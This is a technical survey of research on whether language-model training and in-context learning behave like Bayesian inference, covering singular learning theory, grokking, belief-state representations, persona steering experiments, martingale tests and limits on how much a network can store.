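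One of his examples is a loss of the form $x_1^{2k_1} x_2^{2k_2}$. With $k_1 = 2$ and $k_2 = 1$, the loss is $x_1^4 x_2^2$, which is zero on both axes. The valley along the $x_2$-axis has a flatter floor, with $\lambda = 1/4$ instead of $1/2$. If the weights start on the $x_1$-axis, noise keeps pushing them slightly off it. The valley widens toward the origin, so on average they drift that way, with an approximate force of $2/x_1$ that grows without limit as they get closer. When they reach the origin, they enter the flatter valley and stay in it. The drift comes entirely from the difference in volume, because the loss is the same at every point on both axes.

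For a general smooth loss, Larsson derives a candidate for this limiting motion, in which the weights move toward ever lower $\lambda$, but he does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to it. His result also requires the loss to be *analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. This requirement excludes networks with ReLU units.

The assumption of even noise matters more for SGD. The toy study *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* trained models with one or two weights and found that batch noise vanishes in precisely the flat directions. The spare unit described earlier, whose output is about $vwx$, helps explain why. If the labels contain random noise, random batches still push $v$ away from zero on the arm where $v = 0$, because the gradient with respect to $v$ is proportional to $w$. The average gradient then pulls $w$ toward the centre of the cross, and SGD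 zigzags there. If the output were $v^2w^2x$, both gradients would be zero everywhere on the arm, whatever the batch. SGD would stop wherever it reached the arm, while Langevin noise would keep the weights moving.

In the experiments, when the valley curved upward in one direction, SGD moved to the flattest point, where the posterior also concentrates as the dataset grows. When the valley had no curvature in either direction, the runs stayed spread out along it. In one dimension, SGD with a high enough learning rate escaped from a sharp minimum to a flat one, but no run escaped from one flat minimum to a flatter one.

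Models with two weights are far simpler than real networks, but this mechanism is likely to matter for language models. When a model has learned the true probabilities, the noise covariance equals the curvature, so flat directions get no noise. Larsson lists this kind of noise among the cases his method does not cover.

### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain this as a move from a solution that memorises and has a high $\lambda$ to one that generalises and has a low $\lambda$, both with almost no training loss. They report that estimates of $\lambda$ during training tracked the start of generalisation.

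In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, $\lambda$ rises at each jump, whereas in grokking it falls. The free energy formula allows for both. In the toy model, the loss falls at each jump, which can offset the higher $\lambda$. In grokking, the training loss is already near zero, so only the $\lambda \log n$ term separates the two solutions.

Cullen and colleagues also derive exact formulas for $\lambda$ in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. The networks add two numbers modulo $p$, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With $K$ hidden units, a typical solution has $\lambda = K(3p-1)/2$ as long as the network is not too wide. For $p = 97$ and $K = 100$ this is 14,500, just under half the number of weights. If the solution uses only ten distinct units, $\lambda$ can drop to 1,450. A solution that reuses a few features is therefore far simpler by this measure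 than one in which every unit computes a different feature.

For $p = 97$ there are only 9,409 possible sums, so even the complete dataset has fewer examples than the value of $\lambda$ for the typical solution. The formula is meant for very large datasets and may fail badly at this size. Cullen and colleagues also distinguish which solution the posterior favours from when SGD moves to it. The theory covers only the first, so it does not explain the long delay.

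### From volume to program length

The most ambitious version of the conjecture says that training approximates Solomonoff induction, with its preference for short programs. Ege Erdil set out a simple form of the argument in *My impression of singular learning theory*. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of settings. Define the complexity $c(f)$ of a function as minus the logarithm of the share of settings that compute it. If SGD's long-run distribution over settings is proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, then the probability of ending at $f$ is proportional to

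$$e^{-c(f) - \beta L(f)}.$$

When $L$ is a log-loss and $c(f)$ is close to the length of the shortest program for $f$, this is Solomonoff induction with a tempered likelihood.

The long-run distribution holds for Langevin dynamics but not for SGD, because SGD's noise is uneven, so Erdil goes too far in treating it as a basic fact about SGD. The link between volume and program length is still worth examining separately, since it concerns only the prior.

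The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used gives half of that link, that common functions are simple. It holds because anyone who knows the architecture can assign the shortest codes to the most common functions. A function with a share of $2^{-100}$ then needs only about 100 bits, plus a fixed number to describe the architecture.

The converse, that simple functions are common, depends on the network. A short program that fits into a small part of the network gets a large share, as in Madhow and Wang's proof. But a program of a few lines can loop a billion times, while a network with 100 layers performs only about 100 operations in sequence to compute an output. Many functions with short programs therefore have no share. That is why *proof idea slt to ait* compares training only with the resource-limited version of Solomonoff induction.

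In this argument, the learning coefficient is a code length for weights. Specifying a solution precisely enough to keep its loss within $1/n$ of the minimum takes about $\lambda \log_2 n$ bits. For one million examples, that is about 1,000 bits for solution A in the earlier example and 4,000 for solution B. The architecture defines the language in which this length is measured, and that language may differ greatly from any ordinary programming language. Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* describes experiments he ran with Nina Panickssery, which compared memorising networks with generalising ones on modular addition. The estimated $\lambda$ tracked the description length of what the networks had learned. This is encouraging, but it covers only one task, in which the two kinds of solution differ enormously.

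Different settings of the weights can also have different values of $\lambda$ even when they compute the same function. In Larsson's example, every point on both axes computes the same function, but $\lambda$ is twice as large on one axis as on the other. The axis with the lower $\lambda$ dominates the posterior, though SGD may stop on the other axis.

### Does the theory describe real networks?

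Erdil doubted that singular learning theory adds much to simply counting weight settings. He argued that if all that matters is which function the network learns, the share of weight settings that produce each function already determines the prior, with no need for singularities. He added that if generalisation depended on smooth geometry at very fine scales, the steady reduction in networks' numerical precision should be a problem.

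One reply to his post said that the theory predicts which weights training approaches, not just which function. Training always stops a little short of a minimum. Near the centre of the cross, a small error in the weights hardly changes the output, while on an arm it has a much larger effect. Another commenter accepted that broad valleys attract SGD but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the points where valleys cross. Larsson's drift is such a mechanism for even noise. The toy study found one for SGD too, but only when the valley has some curvature left.

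A more basic objection is that results about infinite data explain too little. Textbook learning theory already guarantees that any method that minimises training error will generalise, given roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ measures how flexible the model is and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted excess error. If $d$ is one million and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 100 million examples. To explain why networks generalise with far fewer, one would have to explain why the functions people care about have a low $\lambda$ in ordinary architectures, but the general theory takes the architecture as given.

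Defenders of the theory reply that experiments must decide how much data is enough, and they point to the toy model, where the formula worked with about 600 examples. This is a fair reply for the toy model, but that model has only 18 weights, so 600 examples is about 33 per weight.

Vaintrob's criticism is the most damaging, because he accepts that some version of Bayesian learning describes training. He objects that exact singularities almost never occur in practice. Suppose the loss in some direction is $w^4 + 10^{-6}w^2$. Strictly speaking, $\lambda = 1/2$, because the $w^2$ term dominates very close to zero. But it dominates only when the loss is below about $10^{-12}$, which would matter only with a trillion examples or more. With any smaller dataset, the posterior behaves as if $\lambda$ were 1/4. The theorem's value is therefore correct only for a dataset larger than anyone has, and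 the useful value is the one estimated by sampling.

Treating the $w^2$ term as zero and applying the theory to the simplified loss works when small effects are clearly separate from large ones, but Vaintrob argues that in real networks they often aren't. When the components of a trained weight matrix are ranked by strength, the strength of component $i$ falls roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the thousandth component still has 6% of the strength of the first, so there is no natural cutoff for treating the rest as zero. In his analysis of this case, the simplified theory is wrong even about how the free energy grows with the amount of data. For modular addition, he cites a different theory, confirmed by experiment, in which the free energy comes from the combined freedom of many neurons rather than from a single singularity.

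He still considers the estimated $\lambda$ a useful physical quantity, similar to a heat capacity, that describes how the loss responds to noise at a given scale. Researchers can use it to compare solutions without assuming that Watanabe's limit applies. The argument from $\lambda$ to program length must then rely on volumes measured at realistic amounts of data, and so far those measurements come from small networks.

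## 2021 to 2025: inferring the source of a text from the prompt

Claim (c) is that a language model continues a text as a Bayesian unsure of its source would. This is easier to test than the claims about weights and functions because it concerns the predictions of one trained network. Testing it doesn't require training thousands of copies or mapping a loss landscape.

### Examples as evidence

The language model GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it gave the highest probability to "Polish". It was trained to predict ordinary text, which rarely looks like this. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the examples act as evidence about a latent context. For example, biographies tend to go from a name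 to a nationality to an occupation. To continue one, a model has to infer from the opening that the text is a biography, and a list of names and nationalities supports the same inference.

They made this precise with *hidden Markov models* (HMMs), random processes that move between hidden states and emit tokens. A latent *concept* $\theta$ sets the probabilities of moving between states. To generate a document, one draws a concept from a prior and runs its HMM. By the cross-entropy proof, a model that exactly fits a corpus of such documents will continue any document according to the posterior predictive distribution, averaged over concepts.

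Prompts are harder, because they don't look like the documents. Few biographies jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and an odd jump like that could count as evidence for the wrong concept. Let $S_n$ be a prompt of $n$ examples, $x$ the unfinished last line and $\theta^*$ the concept behind the examples. The prediction for the answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid S_n, x) \propto \int p(y \mid S_n, x, \theta)\; e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}\; p(\theta)\, d\theta, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}.$$

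If $r_n$ settles at a negative value for every wrong concept, the exponential removes all of them as examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \| \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side is the evidence that the $k$ tokens of one example provide against a wrong concept. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and the delimiter between examples. Suppose every hidden state has a starting probability of at least 0.1 and the delimiter provides no evidence about the concept. The right side is then log 10, or 2.3 nats. If each token provides 0.5 nats, a five-token example exceeds this by 0.2 nats, and 50 such examples multiply the odds in favour of the right concept by about 20,000. Four-token examples don't satisfy the condition but may still work,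 because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For concepts too similar to tell apart, the remaining error shrinks roughly as $1/k$.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens in all, from five concepts. They trained transformers and recurrent networks (LSTMs) on these documents and gave them prompts of up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. When the corpus came from only one concept, extra examples did not help. They did not help either when the corpus contained every possible transition at random, so exposure to varied text was not enough. And the networks failed on prompts from five new concepts, as a Bayesian would whose prior gave those concepts no probability. (Training on far more tasks can change that result.)

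These experiments show that the networks used the prompt to find the right concept, but they are a weak test of Bayesian averaging. The score counts only the top answer, and the theorem covers only the limit of many examples, where one concept has all the probability and averaging makes no difference. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a language model instead selects the most probable concept and predicts from that alone. In the two-author corpus of the first section, such a model would answer 0.80 after three x's and a Bayesian would answer 0.73, but both would get the same accuracy.

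### From concepts to characters

*Simulators*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus, applies the same idea to whole texts. Like the cross-entropy proof, it treats the ideal next-token predictor as Bayesian. If you repeatedly sample a token from such a model and append it to the prompt, the text continues as it might have in the corpus. The post calls the model a *simulator*, and the authors and characters that appear in its text *simulacra*. A simulator is to a simulacrum roughly as the laws of physics are to a person taking an exam, so a simulacrum's wrong answer does not show that the simulator is incapable of producing the right one.

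In Xie's account, a concept stays fixed through the document and the model makes one prediction at the end, whereas *Simulators* treats the text itself as the changing state. Characters enter and leave, several can share a scene, and each sampled token helps to determine who speaks next. According to the post's *prediction orthogonality thesis*, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. A very good predictor of beginners' chess games would predict blunders.

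Most prompts never occur in the training data. In the boldest addition, janus argues that a model can continue even situations nobody has described, because language builds new meanings from familiar parts. Xie's networks failed on new concepts, but those concepts were random and had no familiar parts to recombine, so the failure does not necessarily contradict janus's argument. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle a new pairing of content and form after seeing each separately. The cross-entropy proof does not cover texts outside the true distribution, so it does little to settle the question.

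The post acknowledges part of this difficulty. Many different rules can fit the same training texts and disagree elsewhere, and a text usually omits much of what led its author to the next word. The claim that a model reproduces the processes that wrote its corpus is also ambiguous. It could mean that sampled text has the right statistics, or that the network computes something like the author's reasoning. A low enough loss implies only the first. The post relies on argument and long experience with GPT-3, and neither can settle which reading is true.

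### Looking inside the network

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the inference in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Their data came from HMMs, so they could calculate the *belief state* at every position, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the row of these probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving between each pair of states, Bayes' rule gives

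$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The denominator is the probability of $x$, and it makes the new row add up to one.

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and starts over. A reader who arrives at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, and gives the next digit even odds of being 0 or 1. After reading 0 and then 1, she knows that the random digit comes next. The odds for that digit are again even, but her belief state is different, and so are her predictions for the digits after it.

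The first experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the process and recorded the 64 numbers in its final *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They then used ordinary linear regression to map those numbers to the belief states. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations, emerging gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

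Mess3 is a weaker test than the picture suggests, because distances between its next-token probabilities follow distances between its belief states. A network that stored only its next prediction would therefore show much the same pattern. The second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It can distinguish belief states from predictions because many of its 36 belief states give identical predictions for the next bit. Distances between activations matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to recover the belief states, because no single final vector contained them.

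So the transformer carried information about later tokens that was not needed to predict the next one. This is good evidence of something like a posterior inside the network, for one small source at a time. A corpus by many authors is also an HMM whose hidden state includes the author, so the theory extends to claim (c), although these experiments do not. Neither this result nor matching predictions can identify a unique set of authors, because if a linear map can recover one author, a linear map can also recover that author split into two identical halves.

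A regression also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the regression finds. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

### Adding examples and steering

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A common way to get the vector is to average the activations over texts that show some trait, and subtract the average over texts that do not. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering and examples both act on the odds of a latent concept. Examples add evidence, and steering shifts the prior. With $N$ examples and a steering vector of strength $m$, their formula is

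$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $c$ is the target persona and $c'$ is everything else. The constant $b$ is the log-odds before any examples or steering, $a$ measures how strongly the steering vector acts, $\gamma$ measures how much evidence the examples provide, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less. The persona becomes the likelier one at

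$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $b = -6$ (odds of about 400 to 1 against the persona), $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the switch comes at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this number to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model already trained to follow instructions, and five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer whether it would say them. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a tendency to agree could not be mistaken for the persona. The prompts contained up to 128 questions answered in character. The researchers also varied the strength of the steering, and fitted the constants to average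 behaviour.

The probability of an answer in character rose along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated, and steering moved the curve left or right. On steering strengths left out of the fit, predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Here are the correlations for the other cases:

| Model or task | Behaviour | Switching point |
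|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits that are likely from the start | 0.87 | not given |
| Sentiment labels with their meanings swapped | 0.96 | not given |

A high correlation is easy to get when most curves rise from near 0 to near 1, because a formula with four free constants can fit many such curves. The switching points are a better test because they depend on the effects of examples and steering adding up in log-odds. These effects added up only within limits, since very strong steering pushed the answers toward even odds regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

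The formula departs from Bayes' rule in its last term. If the examples were independent, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred examples count for only ten times as much as one. Bigelow and colleagues added this discount to match earlier measurements of how predictions improve with longer prompts. It makes the model's inference a tempered posterior whose temperature rises as the prompt grows. The discount could be a defect of the network, or it could be correct for real text, where the tenth answer from the same speaker is largely predictable from the first nine and so provides little new evidence.

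The formula also does not establish that steering changes the prior, because it contains only the sum $am + b$, and a fixed amount of extra evidence would have exactly the same effect as a new prior. Later training had taught the model to avoid the answers a psychopath would give, so $b$ is not the share of the corpus that psychopaths wrote.

### Predictions that drift

The strongest evidence against (c) comes from feeding a model its own samples. In the two-author corpus, a Bayesian predictor gives another x a probability of 0.73 after three x's. If we sample the next token from that prediction and append it, an x raises the prediction to 0.78 and any other token lowers it to 0.58. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 0.73. The sampled token contains no new information about the author, so it should not change the prediction on average.

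A model that always predicts from the likelier author alone fails this check. After two x's, that author is B, and the model gives another x a probability of 0.80. One time in five the next sample is a different token, which makes A likelier and lowers the prediction to 0.20. The average prediction after the next sample is therefore 0.68 instead of 0.80. So the check can detect that a model is selecting a single author, which accuracy scores miss.

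Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built a test on this *martingale property*. For tokens or data points $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ it requires that

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } k > 0.$$

The property holds for any *exchangeable* predictor, one that gives a sequence the same probability in every order. De Finetti's theorem shows that exchangeable predictions are those of a Bayesian who believes the data are independent draws from some unknown source. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) shows that these predictions converge as samples accumulate, and treats their limit as the latent parameter. Passing the test proves little by itself, because a model that ignores the prompt and always predicts 0.26 also passes.

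Falck and colleagues gave several language models a series of coin tosses, had them generate more, and compared the results with an exact Bayesian's. After 50 real tosses, most models stayed within the expected range for 25 further samples, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further samples, models left that range more often. When given 100 numbers from a bell curve and made to generate 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on sentences that reported whether patients had a symptom and a disease. In a separate check, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian's would. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

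Falck and colleagues offer one explanation for the drift. If at each step there is a small chance that the model stops treating the text as a list of tosses, this will usually happen somewhere in a long sample. With a chance of 1% per step, it happens in 22% of samples of length 25 and 63% of samples of length 100.

They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, and that a model that violates the martingale property is not following "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". That is too strong, because a model that predicts one token at a time always defines a consistent probability for every sequence, whether or not the order matters. The test rejects only Bayesian inference that assumes order is irrelevant, and claim (c) doesn't require that assumption. Some sources of digits alternate, some count upward, and people who make up random digits switch too often. If such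 sources are in the corpus, the correct posterior predictive over sources violates the martingale property.

Fifty real tosses rule out a source that strictly alternates, but not a document that changes partway through. A model that allowed for such a change would drift over long samples, as these models did. The failures on shorter samples of normally distributed numbers are harder to justify this way. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for web text, so we can't say how much of the drift is an error. *Position*, a 2026 paper on coordinating AI agents, also warns that these tests can be sensitive to the prompt and to a mismatch between the assumed model and the data.

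Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, made the most detailed reply. They measure a departure from the Bayesian answer by the log-loss it adds, which gives each violation a size instead of a pass or fail. If the right probability is 0.73 and a model gives 0.70 or 0.76 depending on the order of the tokens, the violation is clear but adds only about 0.002 nats per prediction, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to remove it. They changed how the network encodes positions and traced the order effects to that encoding. They also found that the predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, by the widest margin when there was little data. This test is easy to pass, because after one toss of heads the raw frequency gives tails a probability of zero.

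The reply and the test are compatible, because a model can be nearly Bayesian at each step and still build up small errors over a hundred samples. This matters in practice because some methods need more than near-Bayesian behaviour at each step. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) assumes Bayesian behaviour to separate a model's ignorance from randomness in the data, and acknowledges evidence that the behaviour is only approximate in long generations. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) develops the martingale approach further, and notes that the violations Falck and colleagues found came from synthetic and toy tasks.

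### When the loss does not decide

Little of this depends on SGD. Xie's theorem assumes a perfect fit to the corpus and involves no optimiser, and Shai's prediction comes from the theory of optimal prediction. We can learn about the training method only from cases where networks with the same loss behave differently.

Xie's own results contain one. These are the figures for the smallest vocabulary, with 64 examples of ten tokens each:

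| Network | Weights | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the largest transformer answered more prompts correctly than the next largest at the same loss, but the gap is within the margin of error and disappears with the largest vocabulary. The LSTM's lead is much clearer. It predicted documents slightly worse than the two larger transformers but answered far more prompts correctly, perhaps because it works more like an HMM.

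The loss allows this because prompts hardly ever occur in the corpus. If a kind of text makes up a millionth of the training data, an extra nat of loss on each of its tokens raises the average loss by a millionth of a nat. The network's behaviour on such text depends on which functions its architecture and training favour, which is the subject of claim (b). The order of the examples also affects accuracy, which varied by 10 to 40 percentage points across all 24 orderings of the same four examples in one of Xie's transformers. Some of this variation may be correct, since token order carries information in an HMM.

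*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found another case by labelling the sources. Developers sometimes put a web address or topic at the start of each training document, and earlier work had found that this helps on some tasks without lowering the average loss. To find out why, Higuchi and colleagues generated text from artificial grammars that expand one symbol into a sentence in five steps. Each step used one of two sets of rules, which makes 32 grammars. Labels at the start of a document identified the rules used in the first step, the first three steps or all five. Half of the documents had these labels and half had blanks. A comparison network was trained only on documents with blanks.

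On unlabelled text, all the networks reached about the same loss. They differed in how often they could turn the opening of a sentence into a grammatical whole:

| Steps labelled in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Simple classifiers that read the activations showed the same pattern. After five tokens, they could recover the grammar from the network trained without labels, but did no better than chance on the networks trained with three or five. The gap had largely closed by 50 tokens.

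*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) helps to explain the trade-off with an equation that splits prediction into inferring the latent context and predicting from that context. Labels supply the context, so the network gets less practice at inferring it and more at writing in a known grammar. With a long prompt the context is easy to infer, and the extra writing practice can help, though in these results it helped with one or three labels and not with five. The average loss hides the weaker inference because sentences are between 32 and 243 tokens long, and only a few of those tokens come at the start.

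For unlabelled text, the best possible predictions are the same for all four networks, since the blanks carry no information about the grammar. The minimum of the loss therefore can't explain the failure on short openings, which is a departure from (c). The failure comes from how training approached that minimum, with labels that made inference unnecessary half of the time. But the experiment varied the data and not the optimiser, so it doesn't show whether SGD was responsible. One could test this by training the same architecture to the same loss with several optimisers, then comparing the networks on short openings and on prompts unlike the corpus. If the networks differed, the optimiser would have to be part of the explanation. Otherwise, the architecture and data would probably be enough to explain the behaviour.

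## 2022 to 2026: what limited capacity does to the learning of many contexts

The proof of claim (c), that a language model continues a text as a Bayesian unsure of its source would, assumes that the model can represent every source in the corpus. Real models have far too little capacity for that. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 2,000 tokens per weight. A model like that has to leave out most of the detail in its corpus, and what it leaves out determines which authors, genres and characters it can imitate.

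### Four kinds of shortage

People often use "capacity" for four different things that can stop a model from learning a rare context.

Storage runs short when the weights cannot hold everything worth knowing about every source. Computation per token runs short when the weights hold the right information but one pass through the layers is not enough to use it. For example, a network might store a grandmaster's favourite openings and still be unable to work out the moves that took him half an hour each. Examples run short when the corpus contains too little from a source. If only one business letter by an author survives, no learner can tell how she would have written a novel. Training time runs short when the corpus has enough examples but SGD has not taken enough steps to learn from them.

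An ideal Bayesian has unlimited memory and computation and draws every possible conclusion from each example, so only a shortage of examples limits what it learns. The Bayesian learner in claims (a) and (b) considers only what one network can compute, so it shares that network's limits on storage and computation. If a context doesn't fit into the weights, the network departs from (c), but this isn't evidence about whether SGD resembles sampling from a posterior. SGD's failure to learn a context counts against (a) or (b) only if the network had room for the context and enough examples of it.

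### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a corpus of a billion tokens contains three contexts. The numbers are invented for illustration. The savings are reductions in log-loss, measured in bits.

| Context | Share of tokens | Saving per token once learned | Total saving | Cost to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.2 bits | 180 million bits | 50 million bits |
| B | 9% | 0.5 bits | 45 million bits | 30 million bits |
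| C | 1% | 0.6 bits | 6 million bits | 5 million bits |

A Bayesian learns all three, because each shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the description of the model. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit of description, the length of C's description puts the prior odds at about $2^{5{,}000{,}000}$ to one against it. The data favor C by a factor of $2^{6{,}000{,}000}$, so C ends up nearly certain.

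A network with room for 80 million bits can't hold all three contexts. A and B fill it exactly and save 225 million bits, while A and C would save only 186 million. The network with the lowest loss therefore leaves out C. This raises its average loss by only 0.006 bits per token, but its loss on texts from C by 0.6.

A larger corpus would not lead the network to learn C. With ten billion tokens in the same proportions, C saves 60 million bits, so the Bayesian learner has even more reason to learn it. But the savings from A and B also grow tenfold, so the network still drops C. With fewer than about 833 million tokens, the Bayesian learner drops C too, because C saves less than the 5 million bits it requires.

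A larger network can be worse than a smaller one at a particular context. If a network must learn each context completely or not at all, one with room for 79 million bits cannot fit both A and B, so it does best by learning A and C. One with room for 80 million bits does best by learning A and B, which leaves out C. Such reversals are less likely in real networks, because they can learn part of a context.

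### How much a weight can store

To measure how much a network stores, researchers need data that it can predict only by memorising. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Given the number of options for each attribute, these facts amount to about 47 bits per person. Every biography appeared in many different wordings, so the network had to learn the facts rather than particular sentences.

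After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, networks of many sizes and shapes stored 2 bits per weight, or the facts about one person for about every 23 weights. After 100 exposures, they stored only 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each left the capacity intact, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

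Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how much of a string a model had memorised by how much further the string could be compressed with the model than without it. Their networks stored about 3.6 bits per weight, averaging 3.51 at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision. This is higher than the figure for biographies, perhaps because reproducing a fixed string is easier than answering questions about a fact in any wording.

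At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each token of its training data. This is far too little to memorise the corpus, so the model cannot reach the memorised solution, which minimises the training loss but violates (c). When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual samples until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, they memorised less about individual samples and learned more general patterns. Limited storage can therefore push a network toward (c) as well as away from it.

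### The effect of surrounding text

The figure of 2 bits per weight comes from training only on useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on a mix with seven tokens of "junk" text for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk cut storage of useful facts by a factor of 20, from about 1 bit per weight to 0.05. With 1,000 exposures, the networks stored roughly 0.77 bits per weight, compared with 2 without junk. Most of the loss at 100 exposures therefore came from too little training, since the networks had room for more facts.

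Adding a token to the start of every useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token contained none of the facts and only marked their source, much as a web address would. Nothing in the training setup specified which mark to favour. In the experiment by Higuchi and colleagues, labels of this kind weakened the network's ability to infer the source of an unlabelled text from a short opening. The same labels can thus help a network store a source's content while giving it less practice at recognising the source without a label.

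Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that mixing a dataset with web text can almost completely prevent a model from learning it. They trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights on similar biographies mixed with ordinary web text. In a model with 70 million weights, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero until they made up more than a quarter of the training tokens. In a model with 410 million weights, trained on biographies of four times as many people, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the 70-million-weight model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing.

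An ideal Bayesian would have learned a birth date from a single clear statement of it. Gu and colleagues explain the failure with a budget like the one for A, B and C, except that the network can divide its storage as finely as it likes. Suppose the loss on web text falls with storage $M$ as $A M^{-a}$, and that biographies make up a share $r$ of the corpus. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the average loss by $(1-r)\,aA\,M^{-a-1}$. A bit spent on a fact saves one bit each time the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by the fact's frequency $f$. The fact is worth storing only if

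$$f > \frac{(1-r)\,aA}{M^{a+1}}.$$

Since all the biographies are equally frequent, they all become worth storing at about the same model size, which is why accuracy jumps.

The formula predicts that the threshold falls as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues estimated $a$ at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which gives an exponent of 1.283, but they measured an exponent of 1.152. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. In three families of published models, larger models could also answer questions about less popular Wikipedia topics, and the popularity required fell roughly as a power of model size.

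Discarding data can therefore increase how much a model learns. The model with 410 million weights had near-zero accuracy when the training mix included all 1.28 million biographies. Keeping only half of the people, while biographies made up the same share of tokens, doubled the frequency of each remaining fact and raised accuracy to 37%. Keeping 56% raised it to 40%, but keeping 62.5% put the facts back below the threshold, and accuracy was again near zero.

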